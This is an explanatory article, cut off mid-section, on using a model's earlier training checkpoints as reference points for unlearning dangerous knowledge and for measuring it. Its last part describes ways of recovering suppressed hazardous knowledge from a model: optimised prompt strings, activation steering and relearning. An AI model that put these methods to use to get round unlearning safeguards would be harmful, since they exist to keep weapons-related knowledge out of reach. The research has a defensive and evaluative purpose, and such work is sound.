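# Using a model's own training history as a reference for what it should not know

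## What does it mean to use an earlier checkpoint as a record of ignorance?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts step by step. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and each copy is called a checkpoint. An early checkpoint has learned little and can do little, so later ones replace it for most purposes, but several research groups have found a use for it. If a finished model has learned something its developer wishes it had not, such as a private person's address or the properties of a dangerous pathogen, an earlier checkpoint of the same model may show how it behaves without that knowledge. A model used as this kind of reference is called an ignorance baseline.

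### Training stages and checkpoints

Training starts with pretraining, which takes most of the time. The model learns to predict trillions of tokens (words or word fragments), largely from the web. Towards the end of pretraining, developers usually switch to a smaller, selected collection, often rich in science, mathematics or instructions, and lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model. This stage is called annealing or midtraining. Developers then fine-tune the model on worked examples of the behaviour they want. The last stage is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts.

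*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for one such run at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models with their data and code. The larger of the two models has 32 billion weights. The team pretrained it on 5.5 trillion tokens, midtrained it in two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, merged the results, and then trained it on another 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text it can handle. These stages took about 47 days, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took about nine more.

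A checkpoint can hold more than weights. According to *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024), the systems at ByteDance also save the optimizer state (running averages of past adjustments, which shape the next ones), the position in the training data, the state of the random number generator, the step count and the learning-rate schedule. With all of these saved, a run can resume where it stopped. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts a full snapshot at 14 bytes per weight, against 2 bytes for the weights alone in the usual 16-bit format. For a model with 32 billion weights, that is 448 gigabytes against 64. Keeping only the weights saves most of that space but does not allow an exact restart.

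Developers save checkpoints mainly so they can resume training after a machine fails. Han and colleagues cite a 54-day stretch of Meta's Llama 3 training with 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected. Developers also use checkpoints to test a model in mid-training and to hand it from one stage to the next. Wan and colleagues report that over six months, ByteDance's engineers had to rearrange a checkpoint to fit a different set of processors 1,870 times to resume pretraining, 13,080 times to pass a model between stages and 19,844 times to evaluate one. None of these uses requires keeping old checkpoints once the run is over, so a developer who wants a record of ignorance has to decide to keep one.

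### Unlearning and the retrained reference

Most of the vocabulary comes from research on machine unlearning, the attempt to remove something from a model after training. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. Much of the early work responded to European data protection law, which gives people a right to have their data erased. A company can delete a row from a database, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can find the weights that hold one document and cut them out of a model. The sure way to remove a document's influence is to take it out of the training data and train a new model.

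That new model supplies the formal definition. Let *D* be the training data. The forget set *F* is the part whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set *R* is everything else. The retrained reference is a model trained from scratch on *R*; papers also call it the ideal or oracle model. An unlearning method takes the finished model and *F* and tries to produce, at far lower cost, something indistinguishable from the retrained reference. Since training involves chance, in the starting weights and in the order of the data, the definition compares probabilities. For every set *S* of possible models it requires

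Pr[unlearned model is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in *S*] + δ

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. The numbers ε and δ set the tolerance. If both are zero, no test can tell the two kinds of model apart.

Successful unlearning in this sense does not require wrong answers about the forget set. A retrained model may answer some of those questions correctly because it generalises from other data, and Triantafillou and colleagues point out that the unlearned model should then answer them correctly too.

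This would disappoint a developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge, because erasing the influence of particular documents is a different goal from erasing knowledge of a topic wherever it came from. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that recognises shapes. The forget set contains two circles and a star. A model retrained without those three items still recognises circles, because many other circles remain in the data, but it fails on the star. To erase "circle or star" as a concept, the developer would have to match a model whose training data contained no circles or stars.

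A forget set made of text nearly always contains only a sample of the text on its topic. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, found that common measures could show that a model had forgotten a novel but show no notable forgetting of fan fiction based on it. Across three model families, three datasets and seven measures, the result on the forget set differed clearly from the result on related text in 61.1% of cases.

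Researchers agree more on the distinction between deleting specified data and removing a topic or capability than on what to call each one. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting specified data. They class work on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, as suppression of a capability. Triantafillou and colleagues call deleting specified data "untraining" and use "unlearning" for removing a whole topic. "Document-level unlearning" and "topic-level unlearning" are safer labels.

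### Why an early checkpoint is attractive

For a document-level request, the retrained reference is well defined, and the only difficulty is its cost. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of their 56-day run on 1,024 processors at $2.75 million, assuming two dollars per processor-hour, and a developer would have to spend most of that again for every new batch of deletion requests. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the retrained model cannot serve as a direct reference at this scale. For a topic-level request, the developer must also find the relevant material. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, gives the example of finding every Harry Potter reference in a trillion tokens. A few models trained without a particular topic do exist, because researchers made them for another purpose. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained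 models from scratch on filtered data to test whether removing a dangerous topic works as a safeguard. They mention that these models can also serve as a test-bed for unlearning methods.

An early checkpoint already exists, and EleutherAI's *unlearn*, a public code collection from an open research group, describes it as "deeply ignorant and trivially available". It has the same architecture as the finished model, which was produced by training it further. A small, badly trained network would also be ignorant of virology, but it would differ from the finished model in many unrelated ways. The differences between a model and its own checkpoint all come from the training in between.

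That training in between also raises an obvious objection, which is that a model without it seems to be of little use. Suppose the training data is numbered in the order of use, and the forget set first appears at position *k*. The checkpoint just before *k* is a clean checkpoint, meaning one that the developer saved before the data in question entered training. While the retrained reference learned from everything except the forget set, the clean checkpoint learned only from what came before *k*. It therefore also lacks every harmless thing the model learned afterwards, which is nearly everything if *k* falls early.

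*Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody proposes to deploy the old checkpoint. Unlearning aims to remove the forget set while keeping the abilities learned later, and the old checkpoint only supplies information about what to remove. This reasoning is sound, but the old checkpoint also lacks much other knowledge, so the method has to extract only its ignorance of the forget set.

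### Three uses and what they require

In unlearning, the checkpoint guides a change to the finished model. Rezaei and colleagues train an old checkpoint on the forget set and subtract the resulting change in its weights from the finished model's weights. EleutherAI instead trains the finished model to imitate the early checkpoint's activations, the numbers a network computes internally, on text about the unwanted topic.

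In capability evaluation, the earlier checkpoint provides a "before" score. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page for one of O'Brien and colleagues' models, gives an example. On a version of the WMDP biology questions that excludes items a model can guess from the answer options alone, the model scored 38.25% at the end of pretraining and 42.97% after annealing, so annealing appears to have added nearly five points.

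Rollback means going back to the checkpoint and training again without the offending data. The checkpoint is then no longer only a reference but the starting point of a replacement model, and the developer has to teach the later material again. A developer can prepare for deletion requests by saving a checkpoint a fixed number of steps before the end of training, as in the algorithm of *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024).

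All three uses require a checkpoint that predates the knowledge. For a known document, this can be checked against a log of the data order, provided the document appears only once. Developers often repeat data, and every checkpoint from the second pass onwards has already been trained on the whole collection. For a topic, a log is not enough, because relevant passages may be scattered through the web text from the first day of training.

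The checkpoint also has to lack the knowledge itself, not just the ability to show it. EleutherAI selects the latest checkpoint that scores close to random guessing on the unwanted topic. The same document warns that part of an unlearned model's network can perform at random and still hold unused knowledge in its weights, and this applies equally to the early checkpoint. The annealing result is a concrete reason for care. The score on WMDP biology questions rose five points in the multiple-choice format, but only from 36.06% to 36.34% when the model rated each answer separately without seeing the options side by side. The annealing data included a large share of instruction examples, so the five-point gain may owe more to practice with the format than to new biology.

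Finally, the checkpoint has to be comparable with the finished model. A shared architecture makes it possible to subtract one set of weights from the other, but a given weight or activation may not play the same role it did half a trillion tokens earlier. EleutherAI therefore first fits a map from the early checkpoint's activations to those of the finished model. Evaluations can also be misleading, because a checkpoint from before fine-tuning does not follow instructions, and a test that assumes it does will understate what the checkpoint knows.

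A hypothetical training run shows how these conditions interact. A developer pretrains a model on 1,000 billion tokens, anneals it on 50 billion more, and then fine-tunes it and trains it with reinforcement learning, using no toxicology data in either of these last two stages. After release, someone discovers that the pretraining data accidentally included an archive of 4,000 restricted reports on toxins.

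| Point in the run | Event | Score on a four-option toxin quiz (guessing gives 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 billion tokens | Checkpoint saved; general web text so far | 25% |
| 600 billion tokens | Checkpoint saved | 31% |
| 620 billion tokens | The archive enters the data, once | not tested |
| 1,000 billion tokens | Pretraining ends; checkpoint saved | 41% |
| 1,050 billion tokens | Annealing ends; checkpoint saved | 46% |
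| After reinforcement learning | Finished model | 52% |

If the developer only wants to remove the reports, the checkpoint at 600 billion tokens is clean. The developer can train a copy of it on the archive and subtract the resulting change from the finished model. Rolling back to the checkpoint instead would mean repeating up to 450 of the 1,050 billion tokens, or 43% of the run, and then all of the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the archive had entered the training data during annealing, the developer would have had to repeat 50 billion tokens.

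If the developer wants the model to know nothing about toxins, the same checkpoint is unsuitable, because its score of 31% suggests that it had already learned something about them from ordinary web text. The checkpoint at 300 billion tokens looks like the better baseline because it scores no better than guessing. But it is 750 billion tokens from the end of annealing, and weights and activations are harder to compare across a larger gap.

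Even the score of 25% may understate what the checkpoint at 300 billion tokens knew. The quiz score rose by six points between the end of annealing and the finished model, although the developer added no toxicology in that period. Some of that rise presumably came from the model getting better at using knowledge already in its weights. If the annealed model had knowledge that the quiz missed, the earlier checkpoint may have had some too. An evaluator who attributed the whole rise from 25% to 52% to knowledge gained in later training would then overestimate how much the model learned from it.

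### Public checkpoint collections

Outside researchers can test these ideas only on models whose developers publish the checkpoints, and preferably the data order too. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) was the first large resource of this kind, with 16 models of 70 million to 12 billion weights and 154 checkpoints for each. The checkpoints are close together in the first 512 steps and then come every 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. Models trained on the same dataset processed the text in the same order, and a tool reconstructs exactly which text preceded any checkpoint. Half of the models trained for about 300 billion tokens on a version of the data without near-duplicates. That version holds only 207 billion tokens, so every document those models processed after that point was a repeat.

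The Allen Institute's models are larger and more recent. *OLMo* (2024) came with more than 500 checkpoints and tools for inspecting the data used at each training step, and the Olmo 3 release extends the record through midtraining and later stages.

The Deep Ignorance suite is smaller but best suited to this question. It has 18 models with 6.9 billion weights each, most with intermediate checkpoints (101 from pretraining and 11 from annealing). Some were trained on unfiltered data and others on data screened for biological threats, under otherwise identical settings. A researcher can therefore compare an early checkpoint of the unfiltered model with a fully trained model that was never given the screened material. This is about as close to a topic-level retrained reference as public models offer. However, even the unfiltered model knows little biology. O'Brien and colleagues stopped adding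 training once it reached 50% on the public WMDP biology test, and it scored 42.97% on the stricter version. That is only 18 points above guessing, which leaves a narrow range for detecting any difference between an ignorant model and a knowledgeable one.

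## When during pretraining does a model acquire a piece of knowledge or a skill?

An ignorance baseline has to come from before the model learned the material, so choosing one requires knowing when that happened. Models learn some skills fairly abruptly, going from failing a task to performing it reliably within a small part of the training run. They usually learn facts more gradually. Each time a fact appears in the training data, the model becomes a little more likely to state it, but it loses part of that gain before the fact appears again.

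### Facts build up and partly fade

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) was among the first studies to follow this process step by step. The researchers needed facts that no model could already have learned, so they had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented entities, such as a government of Mars. They then took OLMo checkpoints from about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens and resumed pretraining on the ordinary data, replacing a small part of it with the passages. In one version, the same passage appeared ten times, 100 steps apart. In another, each appearance was a new paraphrase, and in a third, the passage appeared only once. After each step, the researchers recorded the log probability the model assigned to the missing words in a set of test sentences. Some of these sentences came word for word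 from the passages, some were paraphrases, and some required the model to combine several statements.

The log probability jumped after each exposure and then sank again. The jump was largest for the word-for-word sentences and smallest for those that required combining statements. To measure the fading, the team calculated *R*, the share of the total gain that remained *t* steps after the last peak. It fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of time:

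R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a × log(t₂ / t₁)

Each doubling of the elapsed time therefore erases the same share of the gain, so forgetting is fast at first and then slows. For word-for-word sentences at the 500-billion-token checkpoint, the constant *a* was 0.25 when the model saw the passage repeated exactly and 0.21 when it saw paraphrases. Exact repetition produced bigger jumps but faster forgetting, and after 2,000 steps the gains from the two versions were about the same.

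Chang and colleagues hypothesize from the fitted lines that there is a "learnability threshold". Under this hypothesis, if the gap between two exposures to a fact is long enough for the whole gain to fade, the gains never accumulate, however long training continues. The threshold probably differs between kinds of fact.

The probability a model gives a fact can also rise greatly before the model ever states it. Suppose the right answer to a question starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and each exposure multiplies that by 1.35 after allowing for forgetting. After 20 exposures the probability is about 4%, 400 times higher than at the start, but the model still nearly always gives another answer. After 28 exposures it is about 45%, and the right answer may now be the most likely one. A test that counts correct answers would date the learning to around the last few exposures, although most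 of the increase in log-probability came earlier.

Later studies mostly describe how many exposures a model needs to learn a fact, rather than looking for the moment it learns it. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) drops the idea of a critical point and plots recall against the number of times a fact has appeared in the data. In *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), which studies training with low-precision numbers, models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and they reached the levels of recall it tracks after roughly 10 to 100 exposures. At least some of these models had only 40 million weights. Larger models may need fewer exposures, since Chang and colleagues found that each exposure had a bigger effect on a model with 7 billion weights than on one with 1 billion. They did not find that the effect grew as training went on. If a model learns a rare fact late in training,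 the likely reason is that the exposures took that long to add up.

Models can also forget facts they have learned. For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 small models on Wikipedia, with every mention of a person, place or thing labelled so that they could look up which training steps mentioned it. The models both learned and forgot frequent facts more often than rare ones. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which an already pretrained model with a billion weights was trained on the same documents 100 times. Its predictions of the text improved and then levelled off, but its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. Ordinary pretraining is much less repetitive, but a low score at a checkpoint still does not prove that the model has never learned a fact, because it may have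 learned and then forgotten it.

### Some skills appear within a single checkpoint interval

The best-studied skill that models acquire abruptly is copying a pattern from earlier in the same text. Attention heads are small components of a language model that each bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If "Kowalski" followed "Maria" earlier in a document, the induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Kowalski" the next time "Maria" appears.

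This takes two steps. First, a previous-token head in an early layer marks each token with the token before it, so "Kowalski" is marked as following "Maria". Second, when "Maria" appears again, the induction head in a later layer uses this mark to locate "Kowalski" and copies it. The second step depends on the first, so previous-token heads should form earlier in training.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, confirmed this order in public checkpoints. Howe tested copying by measuring how much better a model predicted a random sequence the second time it appeared. Howe counted the skill as present once the gain reached 2 nats (units of the natural logarithm), or about a sevenfold increase in probability.

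| Model family | Last checkpoint tested before copying appeared | Previous-token score there | Copying gain there | First checkpoint with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion tokens | 0.37 | 0.022 nats | about 2.1 billion tokens |
| OLMo | 8 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.71 nats | 12 billion tokens |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion tokens | 0.22 | −0.14 nats | 21 billion tokens |

At one public checkpoint of Pythia, the previous-token score was 0.37, already about ten times its starting level, while the induction-head score was 0.019. At the next public checkpoint, the induction score was 0.93 and the copying gain was 9.7 nats, which corresponds to a probability about 16,000 times higher. All five Pythia versions that Howe tested, ranging from 70 million to 410 million weights, showed the jump at the same checkpoint. They shared a batch size and context length, which fits earlier evidence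 that such settings largely determine when induction heads form.

Larger models also develop induction heads very early. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined three models in the billion-weight class at a series of checkpoints. Two-thirds of the induction heads in the finished model had appeared after 0.3% of training in OLMo, 0.8% in OLMoE (a related model that uses only some of its weights for each token) and 2% in Pythia. The finished OLMo and Pythia models each had only three induction heads that passed the test, so two-thirds means only two heads in those models.

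The set of heads also kept changing. Xu compared the heads that performed the skill when it first appeared with those that performed it at the end of training, and found that only about a third of all the heads involved were in both groups. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads had almost entirely stopped performing induction by the end of training. A checkpoint can therefore have the same skill as the finished model but perform it with different heads.

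Models learn to copy patterns so early in training that almost any checkpoint worth using as an ignorance baseline can already do it. An earlier checkpoint would lack so much else that its behaviour would be weak evidence about any particular gap in knowledge.

### The date varies from run to run

A network's weights are random before training starts. The seed is the number that determines them, and changing it can change when a skill appears, or whether it appears at all. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested ten seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models learned to continue a repeated string, but at different training steps. At smaller sizes, some never learned it. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

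Howe measured the spread more finely by training 30 small networks on an artificial language with identical settings but different seeds. Copying appeared between step 5,650 and step 7,400, so the slowest run took 1.31 times as long as the fastest. The previous-token head predicted the order in which the runs learned to copy almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.977), a median of 975 steps in advance. The training loss, which measures average prediction error, ranked the runs equally well but only 50 steps in advance.

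The warning was not reliable in every setting. Howe built a second artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful even without induction, and trained ten networks on it under conditions that prevented induction heads from forming. The previous-token head appeared in all ten, so using it alone to forecast induction heads would have been wrong every time. The false alarms disappeared when the forecast also required an early sign of copying. These networks were all very small, and the method works only when researchers already know a skill's precursor.

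Most public collections and commercial training programmes have only one run per configuration, because large runs are expensive. A single run can show when that model acquired a skill or piece of knowledge, but not how much the timing varies between runs. A developer who trains a new model with the same recipe therefore cannot assume that a skill absent at step 6,000 in the first run will also be absent at that step in the second.

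### Tests and checkpoint spacing shift the date

An all-or-nothing score can make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the test accepts only a perfect match. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.5, independently of the others, it gives a perfect answer about 0.1% of the time. If that probability rises to 0.9, it gives a perfect answer about 35% of the time, even though its accuracy on single tokens has less than doubled.

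That does not explain every jump. Baherwani and colleagues also used a strict criterion, counting a skill as present only once the right token is the model's first choice. But they plotted the token's probability too, and it stayed close to zero and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, so copying does seem to be learned quickly. The choice of score matters more for facts, whose probability rises gradually.

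The date also depends on which part of an answer the test scores. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, tested OLMo checkpoints on a translation task that had to be inferred from examples. The model learned to predict the second token of a translation, given the first, well before it learned to predict the first.

The question format makes a similar difference for facts. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested 230 simple facts, such as the capitals of countries, at 105 checkpoints of an OLMo 3 model with 7 billion weights, using six formats that included open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If the model kept all its facts in one store, it should be able to retrieve a fact it knew in one format in any other format it had learned to handle. In 47.9% of the 1,031 testable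 cases, the model had not retrieved the fact in the second format by the expected checkpoint. The figure was 50.3% for a model with 32 billion weights.

Facts often failed to carry over to other formats when the model had first recognised them among given options, but usually carried over when it had first produced them in its own words. A single format can therefore miss knowledge that another would reveal. A search for a checkpoint that lacks a fact should use several formats and date the fact from the earliest point at which any of them detects it.

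Checkpoint spacing limits how precisely any test can date when a model learned something. The true date can lie anywhere between the last checkpoint that fails and the first that passes, and Baherwani and colleagues use the midpoint as their estimate. With Pythia's usual spacing of 1,000 steps, that estimate can be off by up to 500 steps, or about a billion tokens. For OLMo 2, the table above shows only that the model learned to copy somewhere between 1 and 21 billion tokens into training.

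Widely spaced checkpoints can also make a skill seem to appear later than it did. Xu tested Pythia at 1.1 billion tokens and next at 6.3 billion, and so found induction heads at about 6 billion. Howe tested smaller Pythia models at a checkpoint in between and found copying at 2.1 billion. OLMoE's first public checkpoint, taken after 20 billion tokens, already contains induction heads, so outside researchers have no checkpoint from before the heads formed.

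To save time, a researcher may use binary search to find when a model learned a skill, testing a checkpoint in the middle of the run, then one in the middle of the half in which the skill appeared, and so on. This assumes that a model never loses a skill once it has learned it. Baherwani and colleagues found that this held for their tasks, but Howe found that the induction score of the 70-million-weight Pythia fell from 0.93 to 0.36 later in training.

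*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a two-option test on which Pythia models started near chance, 50%, dropped below it early in training and then recovered. A model that scores below chance has learned something that makes it choose wrongly, and its score passes through 50% again as it recovers. On such a curve, EleutherAI's rule of taking the latest checkpoint that scores close to chance could select a checkpoint from the recovery, when the model has already learned a good deal.

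### WMDP scores across training

Nobody appears to have published a curve of WMDP scores across pretraining checkpoints for any model, including the Deep Ignorance models. EleutherAI has released the checkpoints needed to plot one, but gives scores only for the end of each stage. Its rule for choosing an ignorant checkpoint requires scores from earlier in the run, but the description of the method does not include them.

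The published endpoints are more informative when the filtered models are compared with the unfiltered one, as in the following table. The filtered models had both their pretraining and annealing data screened. The question formats are the two introduced earlier, multiple choice and a separate rating of each answer.

| Model | Multiple choice, before and after annealing | Separate rating, before and after annealing |
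|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.25% → 42.97% | 36.06% → 36.34% |
| Weaker filter | 33.53% → 35.25% | 24.72% → 25.74% |
| Stronger filter | 33.29% → 35.37% | 25.65% → 24.44% |

Both filtered models gained about two points on multiple choice during annealing, although the filters had removed most text on the topic. This fits the earlier suspicion that annealing gave the models practice with the format. O'Brien and colleagues also trained an unfiltered and a filtered model further on nearly 99,000 general multiple-choice documents, after removing any that contained terms from their biology blocklist. Both models gained about two points. If practice accounts for two points of the unfiltered model's rise during annealing, fewer than three points remain unexplained. With 868 questions, a single score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the remainder is weak evidence of new knowledge.

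The separate ratings point to an earlier date. The unfiltered model was already 10 to 11 points ahead of the filtered ones on this test before annealing began, and the gap hardly changed afterwards. Whatever knowledge the test detects must have come almost entirely from the first 500 billion tokens, but the published scores do not show when in that stretch the model acquired it.

An outside researcher could fill this gap with the public checkpoints, but the results would depend on the questions chosen. On the original WMDP biology test, O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. Three models scored between 50% and 55% when given the answer options but not the questions. An early rise in a model's score on that test might therefore mark when it learned to spot a likely answer.

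The papers that researchers use as the benchmark's forget set also match its questions poorly. *SHRED* (2026) searched those papers for distinctive words from the correct answers. It found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. Much of the knowledge behind the questions must therefore come from elsewhere in the training data, so a developer who knew when each paper entered training would still not know when the model began to learn the topic.

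### Why shuffled data leaves no clean date

Developers usually shuffle pretraining data, which scatters the documents on any topic across the whole run. Simple probability then shows how early the first one arrives. Let a run contain *T* tokens and *k* documents on the topic, each equally likely to appear anywhere and independent of the others. The chance that one document comes later than position *t* is 1 − t/T. All *k* documents come later than *t* with probability

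P(first document later than t) = (1 − t/T)ᵏ

The expected position of the first document is the sum of this probability over the whole run:

E[first position] = ∫₀ᵀ (1 − t/T)ᵏ dt = T / (k + 1)

If 1,000 documents are spread at random through a run of 15 trillion tokens, the first is expected after about 15 billion tokens, or 0.1% of the run. It has an even chance of arriving within 10.4 billion tokens and a 95% chance of arriving within 45 billion. A checkpoint saved before it arrives would not have been trained on any of the documents, but the model would have barely started to learn.

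A thousand documents is also a low figure for a broad topic. The pretraining data for the Deep Ignorance models contained 410 million documents, and O'Brien and colleagues' narrowest filter flagged 0.94% of them, or about 3.9 million. Each training step processed roughly 4.2 million tokens, so the flagged documents, if spread evenly, come to about 32 per step. The unfiltered model was therefore trained on the topic from its first step, and the only clean checkpoint is the untrained network. The broadest filter flagged 8.42% of the documents, or about 290 per step, although it also caught much harmless biology.

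First exposure is not the same as learning, however. By the same reasoning, the *n*th of *k* documents arrives on average at

E[nth position] = n × T / (k + 1)

Suppose a model needs 30 exposures to learn a fact, which is within the range that *What the Loss Curve Misses* reports. If 1,000 documents in the 15-trillion-token run mention the fact, the thirtieth arrives after about 450 billion tokens, or 3% of the run. If only 40 documents mention it, the thirtieth arrives after about 11 trillion. The mentions are then 366 billion tokens apart on average, so what the model gains from one may fade before the next, and it may never learn the fact.

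A topic consists of many such facts, some common and some rare. The model learns the common ones early and the rare ones late or never, and its knowledge of the topic grows throughout the run. A developer can still look for a checkpoint at which the model has trained on the topic but learned little about it. The data order alone doesn't determine which checkpoint that is, so the choice depends on how much knowledge the developer will tolerate and which test measures it.

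Even finding the relevant documents is difficult. A search for a name misses passages that use a nickname or a phrase such as "the team", but adding nicknames brings in unrelated text. Gottesman and colleagues found that the share of correct results from such searches could fall to 27%, compared with more than 97% for their labelled index. That index covers only Wikipedia, with 3.6 billion tokens, and labelling it took five days on eight high-end processors.

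A developer can clearly date a model's first exposure to a source by holding that source back until a later stage of training. O'Brien and colleagues added a collection of academic papers, totaling 11.45 billion tokens, only during annealing. The checkpoint from the end of pretraining therefore predates that collection and could serve as a clean checkpoint for those papers, apart from any copies on the web pages used earlier. It would not work as a baseline for biological threats in general, because by then the model had already processed millions of web documents that the filters flagged.

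## How can missing knowledge be told apart from suppressed knowledge?

A model may fail a question because its weights don't contain the answer, or because something stops it from giving an answer they do contain. It may have learned to refuse, an unlearning method may have scrambled its response, or it may handle the question's format badly. All of these cases produce the same low score, but only a model that lacks the answer is a sound baseline for ignorance.

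Researchers ask the model questions, vary the prompts, examine its activations, and train it further to see what knowledge returns. Each test reaches deeper into the model than the last. If a test recovers facts that it could not itself have supplied, the model must already have had them. A failure is harder to interpret because a better test might still recover the knowledge.

### How much a near-chance score can hide

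The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions with four options each. A model that guesses every answer scores 25% on average, with a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,273), or about 1.2 percentage points. About 95% of such models therefore score within 2.4 points of 25%, and an evaluator might reasonably treat any score up to 27.4% as a sign of ignorance.

Some models that know a little will also pass. If a model knows *k* of *n* answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

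k/n + 0.25 × (1 − k/n) = 0.25 + 0.75 × k/n

The expected score reaches 27.4% when *k* is about 40. A model that knows 40 of the answers thus has an even chance of passing as ignorant, and one that knows 74 still passes about one time in 20. The score also doesn't show which answers the model knows. Forty facts about a single procedure could matter much more than forty scattered facts about viruses.

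It is just as easy to credit a model with knowledge it lacks. The model that O'Brien and colleagues trained with their strictest filter scored 39.9% on the full set, which would mean it knew about 253 answers by the same formula. But it scored 49.1% on the 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and 34.7% on the rest. When it rated each answer separately, it scored 24.4%. Much of its apparent knowledge was therefore skill at spotting a likely option. Even the 24.4% does not prove that it knew none of the answers, because with 1,076 questions in that format, a model that knew up to about 29 of them could plausibly have scored the same.

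### What other prompts can bring out

The next step is to ask in other ways. O'Brien and colleagues showed the model 16 solved questions first. They also ran an automated search for a string that raised the model's score when placed before a question. They compared their filtered models with an unfiltered model that had undergone circuit breaking. This unlearning method pushes the model's activations on unwanted text away from their original direction and keeps its activations on other text the same.

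The circuit-broken model answered slightly fewer plain multiple-choice questions correctly than the filtered models did. It was also more resistant to prompts that included solved examples, but the filtered models were more resistant on average to the optimised strings. An evaluator who tried only one kind of prompt could have ranked the models either way, depending on which kind they used.

A correct answer under a new prompt is good evidence that the model has the knowledge, unless the prompt supplied the answer or taught the model a trick for the test. If the model still answers wrongly, the knowledge may be missing, or the evaluator may not have tried a prompt that elicits it.

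### Looking for knowledge in the activations

An evaluator with access to the weights can examine the model's activations instead of relying on its answers. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about that property, but the property may not be the knowledge in question.

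In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Yet probes could tell medical words from other words almost as well in the filtered models as in unfiltered ones. The probes did worse at separating text on neurology from text on infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models had learned to distinguish familiar material from unfamiliar material, which takes no knowledge of medicine.

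Changing the activations can mislead in a similar way. O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes that made a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied those changes to other questions. This was surprisingly effective on the filtered models in the multiple-choice format, but it failed when each answer was rated separately. They suspect the search found a general way to do well on multiple-choice questions.

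Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, tried to isolate knowledge of a subject from everything else in a question. They gave a model a question about Harry Potter, say, and then the same question with the name replaced, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

Δv = h(original question) − h(question with the name replaced)

Most of the effect of grammar and wording cancels out. The differences from many questions should point in similar directions if the model contains knowledge of the subject, and scatter if it doesn't. The team averaged the differences in batches and took the mean of 1 − cos² over the angles between the batch averages. The result is 0 when all the averages lie along one line and 1 when they are at right angles to one another.

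The test covered ten models, with 96 questions about Harry Potter and 100 about authors invented for a benchmark. In all ten, the scatter was greater for the invented authors, by 0.686 on average. This average uses the layer that best separated the two subjects in each model, but a layer at a fixed depth did about as well. The test is easy, though, because it compares a world-famous subject with one that none of the models had been trained on.

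Suppressed knowledge proved harder to detect. Peleg and colleagues applied five unlearning methods to three models and tried to recover the knowledge in four ways. Greater scatter correlated with less recovery when the prompt contained examples (rank correlation −0.51). But a related measure of spread correlated with more recovery when the team steered the activations directly (+0.48), as did another when they searched for a string that would trigger the answer (+0.45). Knowledge can therefore be easier to recover from a model that looks more ignorant by such measures.

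Cases where the answers and activations disagreed were the most informative. After one method, a model with 8 billion weights gave answers with no measurable overlap with the correct ones, but its activation pattern was nearly the same as before, which is a strong sign of suppression. Interpreting the reverse, a scattered pattern, would require a model known to lack knowledge of a real subject, and Peleg and colleagues consider training one too expensive. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models come close, but they were not among the ten.

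### Relearning tests

A relearning test trains the model further and checks whether the supposedly missing knowledge returns. The best designs keep the answers out of the new training data, because otherwise the evaluator could not tell whether the model remembered them or had just learned them.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, did this by dividing a set of unrelated facts into two parts. They trained an unlearned model on one part and tested it on the other. Learning the year of one event should not reveal the year of another, but the training gets the model to attempt an answer. They then gave the original model the same training and compared the two on the untrained facts:

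recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

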